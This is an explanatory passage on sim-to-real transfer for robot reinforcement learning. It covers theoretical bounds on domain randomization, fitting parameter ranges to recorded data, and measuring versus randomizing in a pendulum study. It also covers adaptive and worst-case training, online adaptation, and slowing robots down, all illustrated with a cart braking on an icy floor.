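*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) calculates how much less return a policy trained with domain randomization can get in the real world than the best possible policy there. It assumes that the simulator has *M* variants, that training draws each one equally often, and that one of them matches the real world exactly.

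The argument starts from a policy that loses at most *C* points in any of the *M* variants, so its total loss is at most *M* × *C*. The policy with the best average can't have a larger total loss, but all of its loss could fall in the variant that matches the real world. Its loss in reality can therefore be as high as *M* × *C*.

The two cart policies illustrate this. Across 100 variants, one of them icy, B fails in 3% of runs in each variant, so its losses relative to a policy that never fails add up to 300 percentage points. A fails in every run in the icy variant and never in the others, for a total of 100 points. If the engineers choose A for its smaller total and the real floor is icy, the cart will fail on every run.

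To bound *C*, Chen and colleagues consider policies with memory, which can work out from past steps which variant they are in. They prove that the loss in the real world grows no faster than

*D* √(*M*³ *H* log(*MH*)),

where *H* is the number of steps in an episode and *D* limits the average number of steps the agent needs to get from any state to any other. Ignoring the logarithm, an episode four times as long only doubles the bound, so the loss per step is halved. This is encouraging for long tasks. But four times as many variants make the bound eight times as large. The formula omits a constant factor, so it can't give a number for a particular robot.

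Parameters such as friction can take infinitely many values, so training will almost never draw the real one exactly. The bound therefore divides by the probability of drawing a simulator close to the real world. Suppose there are six parameters, and a simulator counts as close only if each one falls within the right tenth of its range. Only one simulator in a million is then close enough, which makes the bound a million times larger. Adding parameters or widening their ranges makes the training distribution more likely to include the real world but weakens the guarantee. Robots often do far better than such worst-case bounds.

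According to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), all known bounds of this kind require, at minimum, that the number of possible actions be finite, but most robots can vary their actions continuously.

Like most learning theory, this proof assumes that no action has permanent effects, so the agent can get from any state to any other. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover catastrophic states, which is its most serious limitation for safety. Chen and colleagues show that the assumption is necessary with an example in which the agent makes a single choice among *M* actions. In each variant, one action leads to a state that earns a reward at every step, and all the others lead to states that earn nothing and have no exit. The agent learns which variant it is in only after choosing, so memory doesn't help, and with 100 variants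 any choice is wrong in 99 of them.

Even when the agent could find out in time, doing so may lower its average score across the variants. In another of their examples, a familiar action earns 0.5 points per step in every variant. A second action earns 1 point per step in a single rare variant and less than 0.25 in all the others. For 100-step episodes, the example uses 405 variants. Trying the second action once would lose more than 0.25 points in each of 404 variants, or over 101 points in total, but could gain at most 50 points in the remaining one. The policy with the best average therefore never tries the second action, so it earns 50 points in the rare variant instead of 100.

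The same arithmetic applies to precautions. If a brake test at the start of each run lowers the score by a quarter of a point and prevents a 50-point penalty for falling in one icy variant out of 405, the policy with the best average score will skip the test. It will test the brakes if the penalty is 1,000 points. A large enough penalty can therefore solve this problem, provided the simulator includes the ice.

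### Fitting the ranges to recorded data

Choosing the ranges by hand takes a lot of work, as *Point Bridge* (2026) notes. Offline domain randomization uses records from the real system instead. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, describe it as a search for the distribution *p* that maximises

Σ log E_ξ∼*p* [*P*_ξ(*s′* | *s*, *a*)],

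where the sum covers all recorded transitions and *P*_ξ is the probability of a transition in the simulator with parameters ξ. In other words, it chooses the mixture of simulators that makes the recorded events most likely. The policy then trains on simulators drawn from this mixture.

They prove that the fitted distribution converges to the true parameters as the number of records grows. Under slightly stronger conditions, more than half of its weight eventually lies within any chosen distance of them. For the example with six parameters, this would mean dividing the bound of Chen and colleagues by at least one half instead of one millionth. But the theorems don't establish how many records this takes.

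They also require records that distinguish the true parameters from all others. If the cart has only ever braked gently, many combinations of mass and floor friction may fit the data equally well. The fitted distribution then approaches the set of these combinations, some of which may predict very different results for an emergency stop. If no simulator in the family matches the real world, the method finds only the best fit. Better data won't make the simulator model the sliding crates if it can't represent them.

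Fitting the ranges can also remove rare dangers from training. The main theorems assume that the real system has one fixed set of parameters. If all the records come from dry days, the fitted distribution will concentrate on dry floors, and the policy will get almost no practice on ice. Compared with a policy trained on a wide range, it may do better on dry days and worse on icy ones. Engineers who know that the floor sometimes freezes should keep icy variants in the training set even if the records contain no ice.

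### Measuring before randomizing

System identification also uses real measurements, but usually looks for a single best estimate of the parameters. Because real trials are costly, engineers have to decide how much to spend on measuring and how much uncertainty to leave to randomization. In *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, Rizvi and Tomar (2026) studied this choice with a simulated pendulum.

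A second simulator stood in for the real pendulum, with a mass and rod length hidden from the learner. In each measurement run, the pendulum moved under random forces, and the learner chose the mass and length that best predicted its noisy speed readings. The learner then trained a policy with these values or with a range around them. The table shows the mean return on the second simulator over ten repetitions. Returns are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

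| Measurement runs | Parameters used in training | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The initial guess | −771 |
| 0 | The whole plausible range, including the true values | −749 |
| 5 | The estimate | about −420 |
| 10 | The estimate | −344 |
| 50 | The estimate | −337 |

Ten measurement runs gave most of the possible improvement. Training on the wide range did little better than training on the wrong initial guess, even though the range included the true values. Rizvi and Tomar explain that one policy trained for the whole range is mediocre on any particular pendulum. Their policies apparently had no memory of earlier steps, so they couldn't identify the pendulum they were controlling. The theory of Chen and colleagues suggests that policies with memory might have performed better with the wide range.

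When at least one measurement run was used, randomizing within 50 per cent of the estimate lowered the return by about 165 to 198 points compared with training at the estimate alone. Without any measurements, randomization helped significantly only when the true pendulum was much further from the initial guess. About five runs were enough when sensor noise was low, but close to fifty were needed when it was high.

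The policies worked well even though the parameter estimates were still poor after 50 runs, with the average error down only from 1.12 to 0.64. A good return therefore doesn't show that the simulator is accurate in situations the pendulum seldom enters. Errors can also cancel out. In an example from Aljalbout and colleagues, a robot pushes a block across a table. High resistance could come from a heavy block, a rough table or both, so a simulator with the wrong combination could still predict the pushing correctly.

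Rizvi and Tomar recommend measuring the parameters that engineers can measure and using randomization for the remaining uncertainty. They limit this advice to cases like theirs, where the simulator uses the right equations and only a few values are unknown. They note that earlier studies of structurally wrong simulators reached different conclusions. In one, pushing the simulated robot with random forces worked about as well as adapting to conditions during operation.

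The experiment measured average return, so it doesn't show how either method affects rare severe failures. Training across a band around the estimate might lower the average and still prevent a disaster, as policy B does on ice. Taking the measurements can also be dangerous, because random actions that are harmless for a simulated pendulum could break a real robot. For the cart, engineers could test the brakes far from the edge, then train the policy with somewhat weaker brakes than the test suggests.

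### Adaptive ranges and worst-case training

Automatic domain randomization, which OpenAI used for the Rubik's cube, starts from calibrated values and adjusts the ranges during training. It tests the policy at the edge of each range, widens the range if the policy does well there, and narrows it if the policy does badly. Engineers don't have to set the final ranges by hand, and the policy gets progressively harder practice. But if the cart keeps failing as friction approaches that of ice, the range doesn't extend that far. A policy can therefore finish training without practising in the conditions where it fails. *Physical AI* points out that the method also adapts only to the parameters that engineers chose to randomize.

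According to *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (2026), the most advanced adaptive methods use real data to guide the simulation. One of them, SimOpt, runs the policy on the real robot, compares the results with simulated ones and shifts the distribution of simulation parameters to match. Neither this approach nor retraining a world model on new experience reveals errors that appear only near a disaster.

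Worst-case training aims for good performance in the hardest variants rather than a high average. One method is to run the policy in many variants and update it using only the runs with the lowest returns. This would favour B in the two-policy example, but it needs enough variants to include the ice. A batch of 100 random variants has a 37 per cent chance of containing none with ice. If ice occurs in only one variant in 10,000, that chance rises to 99 per cent. Rare-event search can find such variants more efficiently than random draws.

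Adversarial training uses a second agent to make the task harder. Liu and David (2026), in *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data*, describe a version by Pinto and colleagues in which an adversary learns to disturb the robot while the robot learns to complete its task. They report that this made policies more robust to changes in mass and friction that were absent from training. Measuring performance under such changes is closer to a test of safety than averaging it under normal conditions, but it doesn't show how often a rare combination of conditions leads to severe harm.

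The choice of worst cases also matters. Robust reinforcement learning, as *Learning When to Stop* (2026) defines it, protects only against the worst dynamics in a set chosen beforehand, as does robust planning with an ensemble. If the set includes a floor so slippery that the cart can't avoid falling, every policy that moves the cart has the same worst result, so comparing worst results can't rank those policies. The adversary can use only the disturbances the engineers gave it, so it will never produce the sliding crates.

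### Adapting during operation and learning from real trials

Engineers can train a policy to adapt to the floor it is on, rather than rely on one behaviour for every floor. In rapid motor adaptation, an encoder compresses the simulator's true conditions, such as friction, into a short description that the policy uses during training. A second network learns to estimate this description from the robot's recent movements and actions. On the real robot, the policy uses the estimate instead and adjusts its behaviour without further training.

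This works well when the robot can sense the change before it becomes dangerous. A walking robot gets information about the ground from every step. The cart gets none until it brakes, which is also why a safety filter can detect a wet floor too late. The policy must also have been trained on similar floors, because the estimate may be meaningless for an effect missing from the simulator.

Engineers can also add real trials to the training data, which can include effects that the simulator lacks. *Physical AI* describes a method that trained policies on both real demonstrations and simulated data. Average success over six real tasks, on a robot arm and a humanoid robot, rose from 45 to 83 per cent. But the test measured only how often the robots succeeded, so the remaining failures could be harmless or severe.

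Real trials can improve the simulator as well. If no parameter value can fix its errors, engineers can train a network to predict the difference between the simulated and the real outcome. Aljalbout and colleagues mention such a correction for the aerodynamic forces on fast drones. For the cart, the network could account for sliding crates if the trial records included loads that shifted during braking. If the cart had never braked hard with loose crates, the network's correction for that case would be a guess.

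The simplest protection against missing effects is to make the robot less dependent on an accurate simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues suggest limiting its speed at first and avoiding aggressive movements, so that errors in dynamics, sensing and timing matter less. If the cart can brake at only 1 metre per second squared on ice, it needs 50 metres to stop from 10 metres per second, but only 2 metres from 2 metres per second. Gentle braking at low speed is also less likely to shift the crates, even if nobody thought to simulate them. However, every trip takes about five times as long at the lower speed.
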